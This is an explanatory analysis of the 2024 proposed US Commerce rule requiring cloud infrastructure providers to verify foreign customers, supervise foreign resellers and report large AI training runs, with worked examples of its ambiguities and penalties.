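# Who judges the customer? Providers and government in the 2024 proposed US cloud identification rule

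## What did Commerce propose in January 2024, and why?

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out cloud computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers US export controls. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have added eleven sections, 7.300 to 7.310, to part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment. No final rule appears to have followed. A separate export rule of November 2026, described in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access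 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), deals with remote access to advanced AI chips.

### Who and what the proposal covered

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is computing, storage or networking that customers rent to run software they choose. The provider owns and maintains the physical machines, while the customer controls the operating system, programs and stored data. Web email is different because its users get a finished program and can't install anything underneath it. The proposal's definition covers both part of a shared machine (a "virtual private server") and a whole machine rented by one customer (a "bare-metal" server). It also covers free trials. Commerce read the definition broadly enough to include proxy services, domain name resolution and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. Domain name registration is not covered,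 because the registrar supplies no computing resource.

The proposal defines a provider as any US person that offers IaaS. This includes a US company that buys capacity from a larger one and resells it, and gives that reseller the full set of duties. The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of US companies because Commerce agreed with commenters who had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the president's order.

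A foreign reseller is a foreign person that holds an account with a provider to resell its service. Many of the proposed duties concern what foreign resellers know about their own customers, but the proposal does not regulate the resellers directly. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, the requirements reach them through their US suppliers.

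Commerce did not know how many businesses the proposed rule would affect. Its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated between 25 and 1,837 providers. The high figure includes all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020, because any of them might also resell IaaS, though Commerce thought most did not. Commerce gave no number for foreign resellers because only the providers had that information. Its estimate of total compliance costs therefore ranged widely, from $270,672 to $171.7 million.

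### The problem the government described

The government's case begins with how quickly a customer can rent, use and abandon a server. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), the executive order behind the identity checks, describes how foreign attackers open accounts with US companies and use them to steal intellectual property or target critical infrastructure. US officials who trace the activity to a rented server then need legal process to find out who rented it. Before they get an answer, the attacker can destroy the evidence and move to another server.

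Even a quick answer might have contained little information. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that the industry collected no uniform set of customer data, though opening an account normally required an email address and a payment method.

Resellers make it harder to trace who is using an account. A court order can compel a US provider to hand over what it knows about an account. If the account belongs to a foreign reseller, the provider may know only the reseller, and the reseller may never have asked who its customer was. Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021) mentions that some observers believed resellers were connected to the attack on Microsoft's Office 365 software, which suggests a link but does not establish one.

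By 2024 Commerce had also begun to worry that foreign attackers could rent large-scale computing to train AI models that would assist or automate their attacks. The preamble to the proposal gives no example of this happening. Commerce could not count the attacks that had already run through US infrastructure, because sophisticated attackers hide their activity, and it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

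Some commenters in 2021 argued that attackers skilled enough to worry about could also get past an identity check. That seems right as far as prevention goes, at least for a state-backed group with stolen documents and a working payment card. The objection is weaker against the rule's other purpose, which section 7.300 puts first, of having records ready when law enforcement asks for them. A customer who gives a false name still has to pay and log in, and the proposal required providers to keep the payment details and the IP addresses used to log in, with dates. Commerce did not estimate how much these records would help investigators.

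### Two presidential orders

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, described it as closing a longstanding security loophole. The order told the secretary of commerce to propose regulations within 180 days but did not itself change any company's duties.

Section 1 of the order, as Trump issued it, dealt with identity. The regulations had to set minimum standards for verifying a foreign person who opened or kept an account, and to specify the records that a provider must hold:

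- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone details
- the internet addresses from which someone used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access

The same section let the secretary exempt a provider, or a type of account or customer. The secretary could do so, for example, after finding that the provider's other security practices were good enough to deter abuse.

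Section 2 gave the secretary a stronger power, called a special measure, to prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them for a named foreign person or for foreign persons in a named jurisdiction. The secretary first had to consult six other senior officials, including the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The secretary also needed reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of obtaining or offering US IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or that the jurisdiction held a significant number of people who did so. The order already contained much of the later division of labor. Companies would establish who their customers were, following a government standard, and the government would decide which foreigners to shut out because of their conduct.

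President Joe Biden reversed many of Trump's late orders but, as Nextgov reported, kept this one. Commerce still missed the 180-day deadline. On 24 September 2021, the department published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask questions before it drafts a rule.

Commerce received twenty-one comments on its earlier notice. Some asked it to allow risk-based methods, meaning that each company would fit its checks to its own products and customers and adjust them as threats changed. Commerce had raised a similar idea in the notice, where it asked about a "blended" approach: a few fixed minimum requirements, with companies developing their own programs beyond them. The 2024 text follows that pattern closely. It fixes the information a provider must collect but lets the provider choose how to verify it. The discretion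 that companies would have had over identity checks was therefore hardly a late concession to industry, since Commerce had suggested something like it before the comments arrived.

Some other commenters opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the order. Others predicted that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to non-American clouds.

More than two years passed before the proposal appeared, and in that time the mandate grew. Executive Order 14110, Biden's long order on AI of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full, gave Commerce two further instructions. Section 4.2(c) allowed 90 days to propose that providers report any foreign person who transacts with them to train a large AI model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to define such a model through technical conditions. Until it did, an interim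 test applied, with two parts that both had to hold:

- training the model takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer)
- the training runs on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

A cluster of that capacity, running at its full 10^20 operations per second, would take 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

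Under section 4.2(c) of the order, a provider would also have to bar foreign resellers from reselling its service unless they reported such training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. Section 4.2(d) called for rules, due within 180 days, that would require providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of the resellers' own foreign customers. It listed nearly the same records as the 2021 order but omitted the national identification number, which Commerce also left out of its proposal.

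The AI order's 90-day deadline fell on Sunday 28 January 2024, and the proposal went on file at the Federal Register the Friday before. It looks very much as though that deadline prompted Commerce to propose the older order's rule along with the one the AI order required.

Both mandates rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency here dates from April 2015 and concerns malicious cyber activity. Whether IEEPA authorizes everything in the proposal is debatable.

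### Five decisions about a customer

A customer risk judgment is a decision about who a customer is, whether its conduct or project is dangerous, or whether a company may serve it. Providers were already making some of these judgments before 2024. Arnold & Porter noted that, under export controls and sanctions, US companies were already expected to know their customers and how those customers would use a product. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Commerce compared the new checks to the "know your customer" duties of other industries.

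The judgments depend on different facts, which different people hold. A provider sees the identity documents, payment card and log-in addresses, so it is well placed to say who opened an account. It may also see odd behavior on its machines, although an attack and a legitimate security test can look alike. An intelligence agency may know that a customer with valid documents works for a hostile government, which no provider will learn from a sign-up form. Training runs are hard for everyone to judge. A provider can count the chips and hours used, but it can't tell from them what the finished model will be able to do.

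The proposal divides these decisions as follows, together with a fifth about the provider itself.

| Decision | Section | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | 7.302; 7.303 for foreign resellers | The provider, or the foreign reseller for its own customers |
| Is the customer's conduct suspicious? | 7.306; 7.303(e) for foreign resellers | The provider or foreign reseller that runs an abuse deterrence program; the provider, where the conduct of its foreign reseller is in doubt |
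| Is a training run dangerous enough to report? | 7.308, with a definition in 7.301 | Commerce sets the technical conditions; the provider or foreign reseller decides whether a transaction could meet them |
| Must the customer be excluded? | 7.307; 7.302(d)(3) for unverified customers | Commerce, by special measure; the provider or foreign reseller, where it cannot establish identity |
| Are the provider's own checks good enough? | 7.304 and 7.305; 7.306 for exemptions | The provider certifies them; Commerce assesses them and grants or refuses exemptions |

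The proposed rule would require a provider to have a customer identification program (CIP), which is a set of written procedures for collecting customer information, verifying foreign customers and keeping records. The procedures would have to let the provider reasonably believe that it knows the customer's true identity. They would also have to specify when the provider will refuse or close an account because it cannot reach that belief.

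The proposed rule treats customer conduct unevenly. A provider with an ordinary CIP would have to describe to Commerce the tools it uses to detect malicious activity, but the rule gives it no standard for judging what a particular direct customer is doing. The detailed provisions on red flags, the patterns or activities that indicate possible malicious cyber activity, are all in section 7.306. They belong to the abuse deterrence program, a provider's program for detecting and responding to red flags, which Commerce could accept in place of a CIP. Only a provider applying for that exemption would have to write such a program.

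The reporting duty for AI training was unfinished when Commerce published the proposal. The definition in section 7.301 refers to technical conditions that Commerce would issue later in interpretive rules, so commenters had to judge the duty without knowing exactly what would trigger it. They had only the interim threshold in the 2023 executive order to go by.

Providers would face the penalties even where Commerce writes the test. Under section 7.309, failing to maintain a CIP or file a required report would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

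## What did providers decide when they checked who a customer was?

A provider would first have had to decide whether its own product was IaaS, because the identity checks in section 7.302 apply only to IaaS. The proposal defines IaaS by whether the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". That wording poorly fits the content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution that Commerce wanted to include. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud companies, data centers, web hosts and domain registries, gave the example of a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a user's traffic and relays it through another server. A VPN customer picks a server location and little else. A customer of a content delivery network chooses which files the network stores, but doesn't run programs on it.

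The coalition seems right about the wording of the definition. Commerce's reading appears to rest on a looser idea in the preamble, that a service counts when the customer pays a third party for access to hardware that the customer doesn't manage. The choice of reading affects how many people providers would have had to judge. According to the coalition, Commerce assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year for each provider. The coalition contrasted this with nearly 200 million live websites and billions of VPN users. Those worldwide totals overstate how many customers providers would have had to check, because only some of these users deal with American companies. Even so, 1,000 new accounts a year looks far too low for a popular VPN company.

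### Sorting American customers from foreign ones

Every CIP must begin with procedures for determining whether a potential customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. If they all are, the rest of the rule does not apply to that account. The provider must also use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. The proposal sets these requirements but leaves the provider to choose what to ask and which answers to accept. A US reseller can avoid some of these choices by adopting its supplier's CIP, if the supplier agrees.

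The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a US person as a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under US law, or "any person located in the United States". Under the last part, a French student who rents a server from a dormitory in Boston is a US person, and so perhaps is a tourist in a Boston hotel, since the proposal doesn't explain what "located" means. An American in Berlin is also a US person, but is harder for a provider to recognize because the IP address and probably the billing address will look foreign. An attacker in another country who connects through a proxy in Virginia will look American.

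The proposed rule contains two standards for checking someone who claims to be American. Paragraph (d)(1)(i) exempts the account if the provider "determines" that everyone involved is a US person, so a plausible billing address and nothing suspicious might be enough. Paragraph (d)(2)(iv) exempts it if the provider "verifies" this through the same procedures it uses for foreigners. Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would not have to verify accounts opened by or for US persons, unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. That favors the lighter standard, but a provider facing penalties might not want to rely on it.

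The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers would have to check everyone to find the foreign customers. This is hard to deny when it comes to sorting foreign customers from domestic ones, because a provider can't know who is foreign before asking. The coalition also argued that only extensive document checks on every potential customer would clearly comply. The proposed rule doesn't support that claim, since it allows verification without documents.

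The preamble and the text also differ on how much information providers would have to collect from Americans. The text lists minimum data for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but in the preamble, Commerce said a CIP would collect the same minimum data from all prospective customers. A provider could stop under the text once it had a name and good evidence that the customer lives in Ohio, but under the preamble it would also need the customer's telephone number and payment details.

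The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit that works on digital privacy and other individual rights, worried that few documents would prove that a customer is a US person. It described a US person as, generally, a citizen or a green-card holder, and reasoned that a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate prove this, but a driver's license doesn't, because foreign visitors can obtain one. This description leaves out people who are US persons simply because they are in the country, whatever their nationality. For them, a driver's license with a local address is at least some evidence of where they live. The objection is therefore weaker than it first looks for customers in the United States. It holds for Americans abroad, who can't rely on location. They include some of the people the center was most concerned about, such as journalists and business people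 who travel often.

Commerce had not settled whether the proposed data would let providers tell foreign customers from others, and it asked commenters about this. The coalition wanted mass-market services exempted altogether. For other services, it wanted a safe harbor, meaning a practice that counts as compliance by definition. A provider could treat a customer as American based on a US IP address at sign-up, a US billing address or the customer's own certification. Providers would have found this cheap and clear. But the coalition also wrote in the same comment that determined attackers could mask their location with widely available services, and the IP address test would not stop those attackers.

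### Collecting the data and forming a belief

Once the provider has identified a foreign customer or a foreign beneficial owner, it must collect a minimum set of data and may ask for more. Most of the required list follows the 2021 order, with some additions. A business must give every name under which it has traded, the jurisdiction under whose law it is organized and the names of its beneficial owners. Customers must state the locations from which they will use the service. Payment information includes the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and unduly burdensome. It also did not require a date of birth.

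Providers can't meet one requirement as written. They must obtain all the information "prior to opening an Account", but this includes the IP addresses from which someone uses or administers the account and the time of each access, which can't be recorded until the account is in use. Commerce presumably meant providers to collect these records after opening the account, since the same line connects them with ongoing verification.

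The provider must then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both. Its CIP has to name any documents it will accept, explain how it will establish that they are valid, and describe any other methods it uses. The provider chooses how to verify identity, and the text gives no examples. One company might ask for a passport scan and a live photograph, while another might compare the name, address and card details with a commercial database.

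Whichever methods a provider chooses, it must form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. The belief needs sound grounds, but it can still turn out to be false. A provider with sound procedures could comply even if it opened an account for someone with an excellent forged passport. Accepting every name without checking would not comply, even if all the provider's customers happened to be honest.

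If the usual methods fail to verify a company or other entity, or leave the provider doubting who it really is, the CIP must provide for checking the people behind it as well, including whoever signs for the account. The provider decides when to do this, and how much more to ask, based on its own risk assessment. The CIP must also require customers to report new beneficial owners after the account opens, and it must provide for periodic checks that the customer's information is still accurate. The text sets no interval for these checks.

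### Who owns the customer?

The rules on beneficial owners leave room for judgment, even with a 25 percent threshold. Suppose a software firm organized in Delaware has three owners: an American with 40 percent, a Brazilian in São Paulo with 35 percent and a second American with 25 percent. All three are beneficial owners, because the threshold is "at least 25 percent". The firm is itself a US person, but it is not exempt, because the exemption also requires every beneficial owner to be a US person and the Brazilian is not one.

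The provider must therefore verify identities, but it is less clear whose. The text refers to "the potential foreign customer and beneficial owners of the Account", which could include the two Americans, but in the preamble Commerce mentioned only foreign account owners and foreign beneficial owners. If the Brazilian owner moved to Miami, location alone would make that owner a US person, and the account would fall outside the rule.

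Five foreigners living abroad could each own 20 percent of a Delaware firm. None of them would reach 25 percent, so the firm would have no beneficial owner by ownership. Whether it had one at all would depend on the other half of the definition, which covers any individual who "exercises substantial control". The proposal does not define this phrase, and Commerce asked commenters what it should mean.

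If one of the five runs the firm from abroad, that owner presumably has substantial control, and the provider must verify. But suppose that the five have hired an American manager and settle large questions by majority vote. One provider could decide that only the manager has substantial control and treat the account as wholly American. Another could decide from the same facts that the owners control the manager. (If the firm were organized and based abroad, it would be a foreign customer, and the provider would have to verify it whoever was in control.)

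Banks have a firmer rule for such cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, a bank identifies each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of a company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. Every such customer therefore has between one and five beneficial owners, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations. The firm with five equal owners would name its manager, and the bank would not have to work out what substantial control means.

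A bank may also rely on what a company tells it about its owners, unless the bank knows of facts that call the answer into question. It can skip the inquiry for many publicly traded companies. The proposal includes neither concession. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers rarely, if ever, asked customers about beneficial owners, and that ownership information is often private and commercially sensitive. The proposal's text supports this complaint, because a provider would have had to look into the ownership of a listed foreign manufacturer that wanted one small server, without a clear right to accept the manufacturer's answer.

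On 13 February 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens a new account, according to its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026).

### Customers who fail the check, and the records that remain

Section 7.302 would leave the provider most of the choices about customers it can't identify. After verification fails, the provider could close the account or instead apply "other measures", such as additional monitoring. Read literally, this would let a provider keep serving a foreign customer it had never identified. Section 7.304 suggests otherwise, because the provider would have to tell Commerce the date on which it will close any account that remains unverified.

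The proposed rule also seems inconsistent about timing. The provider must have procedures for verifying a customer "prior to opening the Account", yet the CIP should also set the terms on which a customer may use an account while verification is under way. The suggested terms include restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The two provisions might be compatible if the second applied only to existing customers, but the rule doesn't state that limit. Commerce asked in the preamble whether providers should be able to grant access before verification succeeds, so it had probably not decided. The answer would matter a great deal to a company whose customers expect a working server within minutes.

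The CIP would also have to provide some form of redress for legitimate customers who fail the check and for people whose stolen details were used to open an account. Providers would design the process. The proposal sets no deadline for an answer and no right of appeal outside the company, so an honest customer with unusual documents would depend on the provider's willingness to review the case.

The rules on records are more definite. For foreign customers and beneficial owners, the provider must keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document it relied on, the methods and results of its checks, and a record of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. It must keep all of this for at least two years after the account closes or is last used. The file on a regular customer could therefore become large. If a customer opened an account in 2025 and last logged in during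 2035, the provider would hold the original information until at least 2037, along with the access records from the years in between.

The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to accumulate copies of passports and green cards, because a provider that might be audited will want proof of its checks. The proposed rule doesn't require copies, since a description is enough, and its minimum record doesn't cover customers the provider has found to be American. But nothing in the rule counters the incentive to keep copies, and a provider may keep an American's passport scan for as long as it likes. The center asked Commerce to require providers to destroy such documents promptly after the check. That seems an easy fix, and Commerce had itself asked about secure deletion for accounts that only US persons own and use.

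The center objected that the two-year rule for foreign customers applies regardless of risk, and that the stored data would attract the kind of attackers the rule was supposed to deter. Commerce chose two years to give investigators time to obtain the records after they begin to suspect an account.

### The bank rule and the missing list

Much of section 7.302 closely follows the wording of *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220). Both rules use reasonable belief as the standard, but they differ on several points.

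| Point | The proposal | The bank rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to verify | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, after sorting all customers | New customers of any nationality, with exceptions such as government bodies |
| Limit on effort | None stated apart from reasonable belief | "To the extent reasonable and practicable" |
| Date of birth and identification number | Neither required | Identification number for all; date of birth for individuals |
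| Examples of documents | None | Driver's license, passport, articles of incorporation and others |
| Time of verification | Before the account opens, with provision for use while checks continue | Within a reasonable time after the account opens |
| Comparison with government lists | No requirement | Lists of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury designates |
| Retention of identifying information | Two years after closure or last access | Generally five years after closure |

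The missing list matters most for a rule aimed at attackers. A bank's customer identification program must include procedures for checking whether a customer is on a designated terrorist list. This duty may have required little in practice. In an answer dated January 2004 in FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, regulators said they had not yet designated any list. Banks already had to check the sanctions lists of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control under separate rules.

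Commerce seems to have expected providers to do something similar. In its cost analysis, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted "due-diligence checks using government lists of known malicious cyber actors" among the likely tasks of running a CIP. The analysis doesn't name the lists, and Section 7.302 doesn't include this step. Commerce may have left it out by mistake, or may have assumed that providers would check lists anyway.

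The provider would decide whether to check customers against lists, which lists to use, how close a match must be and what to do about a match. A foreign customer might give a real name, present a genuine passport and be under indictment in the United States for hacking. The provider would have a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, and section 7.302 would require nothing more. Sanctions law might forbid the account, and Commerce could impose a special measure, but only if the government had already acted against that person.

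The proposal gives providers no government list of dangerous customers, so a provider that wants to keep out known attackers has to identify them itself, and a less careful competitor can accept the customers it rejects. With a list, the government would have judged who was dangerous, and the provider would have had to match names. A list would not entirely solve the problem, because many people share a name and the proposal does not require a date of birth or identification number, which would help tell them apart.

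### Was "risk-based" a standard?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that "risk-based" gave providers no standard for compliance. Under the proposal, a provider would assess its types of service, how customers open accounts, the identifying information available and its customer base. The coalition objected that the proposal did not tie any assessment result to a particular step. A company whose service had minimal computing power and almost no potential for abuse still could not tell how little checking would be enough and, facing a possible $250,000 penalty, would probably check too much.

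The bank rule is hardly more precise. It lists nearly the same factors and doesn't say how to weigh them, but banks also have official guidance on how to apply it. According to FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners, a bank need not confirm every piece of information, only enough to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. The manual encourages banks to check more than one document because forgeries are common. Under the manual, minor weaknesses alone do not make a program inadequate. FinCEN's guidance even covers a child who opens a savings account when bank staff visit a school. The bank may accept a student card or ask the teacher who the child is.

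Providers had no comparable guidance for a stranger who signs up from another continent. Commerce asked whether it would help to refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, but it did not include a reference in the proposed rule. The coalition's objection is therefore stronger as a request for guidance than as a criticism of the term "risk-based". Guidance could have come later, as it did for banks, whose regulators issued their answers in 2004 and 2005, after the bank rule had taken effect. Until Commerce issued guidance, a provider might have learned whether its judgment of risk was acceptable only when Commerce inspected its CIP.

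## Who would have checked the judgments of providers and resellers?

Commerce would not have read most customer identification programs before providers began to use them. Each provider would have written its own program, put it into effect and certified to Commerce that it met the standards. The provider would also have been responsible for its foreign resellers, which would have judged their own customers. Commerce would therefore have depended on American providers for most of what it learned about foreign resellers.

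### What Commerce would have seen

The certification form in section 7.304 is mostly about a provider's methods. The provider would describe the tools it uses to verify foreign customers, how it learns of changes in a customer's ownership, how it detects malicious activity and large AI training runs, and how it makes its foreign resellers keep CIPs. It would also have to supply:

- the number of its customers, and of its employees in IaaS and related services
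- a description of its services and customer bases in foreign jurisdictions
- a list of its foreign resellers
- its process for reporting malicious activity to the authorities
- the number of accounts that belong to foreign customers it has not verified

On the form, a provider would have to state when it opened each unverified customer's account, what it will do to verify the customer and by when, and how it will stop people who fail the check from signing up again. It would not have to give comparable information about customers who passed. A provider that accepts almost any document will have few unverified accounts, so its form could look better than a stricter competitor's.

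A new provider would have to file before opening its first account for a foreign customer. After that, every provider would certify each year that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for changes in its services and the threats it faced. It would also attest that it had recorded how many times it failed to verify a customer and how each case ended. Between annual certifications, it would have to give separate notice of any material change to the CIP.

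The proposal is inconsistent about which counts providers would report to Commerce. The rule text requires providers only to keep track of failed verifications. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said providers would report how often verification failed, and its paperwork estimate adds the number of times a provider refused to open an account. Section 7.304 doesn't require the number of refusals, though it is the only figure that might have shown Commerce that a provider was turning away too many people.

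BSA (2024), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, objected to reporting customer numbers and foreign customer bases. It argued that specific attackers misuse these services and that broad business data would not help to stop them. That seems right about customer bases, but the customer count would clearly help in interpreting the number of unverified accounts. Forty such accounts would be alarming at a company with fifty customers but not at one with half a million.

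BSA also wanted providers to file only after a significant change to their CIP, since most annual certifications would contain little new information. This would save work on both sides, but a provider that never revised its program would not have to disclose that.

### Inspections at Commerce's discretion

Commerce could ask for a copy of any CIP, including a foreign reseller's, and the provider would have ten calendar days to produce it. If Commerce found the CIP inadequate, it would tell the provider what was wrong and set a reasonable time for fixing it. The provider would then resubmit the CIP for another inspection.

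Section 7.305 would also let Commerce carry out "compliance assessments" of providers it considers risky. Commerce would have "sole discretion" over how to evaluate the risk and over the time and manner of the assessment. It could use the provider's certifications, public information and anything else it obtained. Relevant factors would include whether attackers are using the service or are likely to, and whether the provider has failed to file a certification.

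After an assessment, Commerce could recommend changes, return to see whether the provider had made them, or request an audit. Failing to make the recommended changes is itself one of the listed risk factors, so a provider that declined them could expect another assessment.

Commerce could also refer a transaction, or a class of transactions, to its existing review process for information and communications technology, under which it can prohibit some of them. The government would then be judging a particular transaction rather than only the provider's program. Section 7.305 provides no appeal against an unfavorable assessment.

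Commerce planned to do all this with few staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost to the government at $409,200, based on 500 notifications and two employees each spending ten hours on every notification, at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The published total would pay for 4,000 hours of work, or just over four hours for each of the 929 companies that Commerce expected to update and certify a CIP. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the definition of IaaS better fitted a Census category with over 17,000 firms, which would leave about 14 minutes for each. With so little time, Commerce would probably have had to accept what most providers told it without checking.

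### Penalties for checking too little

The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a violation involving a $2 million contract could cost a company $4 million. Before imposing a civil penalty, Commerce would have to explain it in writing and give the company 30 days to object.

Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, that the government enforces most of its economic sanctions with the same penalties. The fines can be substantial when a company has committed several violations or an offense continues.

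The listed violations include failing to maintain a CIP, failing to file a certification, continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that has no CIP, disobeying an order from Commerce and making false statements. None of them covers wrongly refusing a customer. A provider's CIP must include some form of redress, so having no redress procedure might be a violation. But a provider that has a procedure, follows it and still turns away an honest applicant has broken no rule. Section 7.310 invites anyone who learns of a likely violation to notify Commerce, but this applicant would have no violation to report.

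The risk of a penalty could lead a cautious provider to refuse a customer. Suppose it expects to earn $100 from a foreign customer whose documents look unusual. If it thinks accepting the customer carries more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of a $250,000 penalty, refusing is cheaper. Checking the documents more closely might cost the full $100.

Suppose the provider expects a $400,000 profit on the $2 million contract. It would break even if the chance of the $4 million penalty were one in ten, and it could afford to investigate the customer thoroughly first. Providers would therefore have the most reason to refuse small customers, such as students, individual programmers and new businesses in countries whose documents they don't recognize.

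A single mistake would be less dangerous than these sums suggest, because a provider with sound procedures could accept an attacker without committing a violation. But the provider would have to guess whether Commerce considered its procedures sound. The coalition complained that companies would get no assurance about their risk-based decisions until it was too late to change them.

That goes a little too far, since Commerce would point out defects in a written CIP and allow time to fix them. However, the proposal doesn't rule out penalizing a provider for the months before it corrected its CIP. The safe harbors the coalition requested would have helped, because a provider that knew how much checking was enough would have less reason to refuse doubtful cases.

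BSA asked Commerce to drop the criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, calling them disproportionate and the civil penalties more than sufficient. The criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, so an honest error about a customer would not have sent anyone to prison. The penalties might still worry an employee who has to sign the annual certification. Under section 7.309, a statement to Commerce remains in effect until the company corrects it, so a certification that was accurate in January could become misleading by June if the company changed its program without telling Commerce.

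### How a provider would have supervised a reseller

A provider would have to "ensure" that each of its foreign resellers maintains and implements a written CIP. It would decide whether the reseller had adequate procedures and was following them, but would not have to verify the reseller's customers again. Every year it would collect from the reseller the same kind of information that it certifies about itself and send this to Commerce. It would also have to notify Commerce before supplying a new foreign reseller.

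Commerce assumed that roughly half of all providers had at least one foreign reseller, and asked commenters whether this was right. Its cost analysis allows about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to explain the rule to resellers and help them set up their programs. Commerce expected the resellers to comply, so the estimate includes nothing for investigating one that didn't or replacing the business it brought in.

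Section 7.303(e) requires a provider to "take steps to close" a reseller's account once the provider receives evidence that the reseller has failed to maintain or implement a CIP, or has not made good-faith efforts to prevent malicious use. The provider must also report the malicious activity to the authorities where relevant. It must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problems, or if continuing "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use.

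The law firms Arnold & Porter and Cleary Gottlieb both described these as separate steps, which follows the text of the proposed rule. The preamble is stricter. Commerce wrote there that the provider must end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence, and it didn't mention a chance to fix anything. Slack and colleagues summarized the preamble's version.

### From first evidence to termination

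Suppose a provider in Texas supplies a reseller in Lisbon that has 400 customers. On 1 March a hospital in Ohio tells the provider that an attack on its network came from an address the provider had assigned to the reseller. This is evidence about one of the reseller's customers, but not yet evidence against the reseller, which may have checked that customer properly.

The provider asks who rented the server. On 5 March the reseller sends a first name and an email address, and admits that it never asks customers for anything else. The provider now has evidence that the reseller is not implementing a CIP, so it must take steps to close the account and report the attack. The text doesn't specify the steps, but the provider might block new customers, give notice of closure and allow the reseller two weeks to verify its existing customers.

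On 20 March the provider checks a sample of the reseller's records and finds the same gaps. It now knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, and it must end the relationship. The deadline for doing so depends on which part of the proposal the provider follows.

| Version of the duty | What starts the 30 days | Last day to terminate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | The provider learns on 20 March that the problem remains | 19 April |
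| Preamble, evidence of a CIP failure | The reseller's answer on 5 March | 4 April |
| Preamble, evidence of malicious activity | The hospital's report on 1 March | 31 March |

The 31 March deadline would apply even if the reseller had checked the attacker's passport and closed the account within an hour of hearing about the attack. Commerce is very unlikely to have intended this, since any reseller with enough customers will eventually have one who carries out an attack.

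Even if the reseller had verified everyone by 20 March, the provider would still have to decide whether keeping the reseller "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. Taken literally, that phrase covers almost any reseller, because bringing in users the provider doesn't know increases the risk a little. It would be more sensible to compare the reseller with an ordinary one that follows the rules, but the text doesn't specify a comparison. BSA objected that it was unclear how a provider would assess this risk, and that seems correct.

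The penalties would again make dropping the reseller the safer choice, because only keeping it might turn out to be a violation. If the provider dropped it, up to 399 other customers, whose names the provider might not know, would lose their servers. The proposal has no procedure for moving them to another supplier.

Commerce wrote a gentler procedure for resellers that fail to report AI training runs. The provider would ask for an explanation, then suspend service if the failure continued, and could resume it after receiving adequate assurances. The same steps would have worked well in section 7.303.

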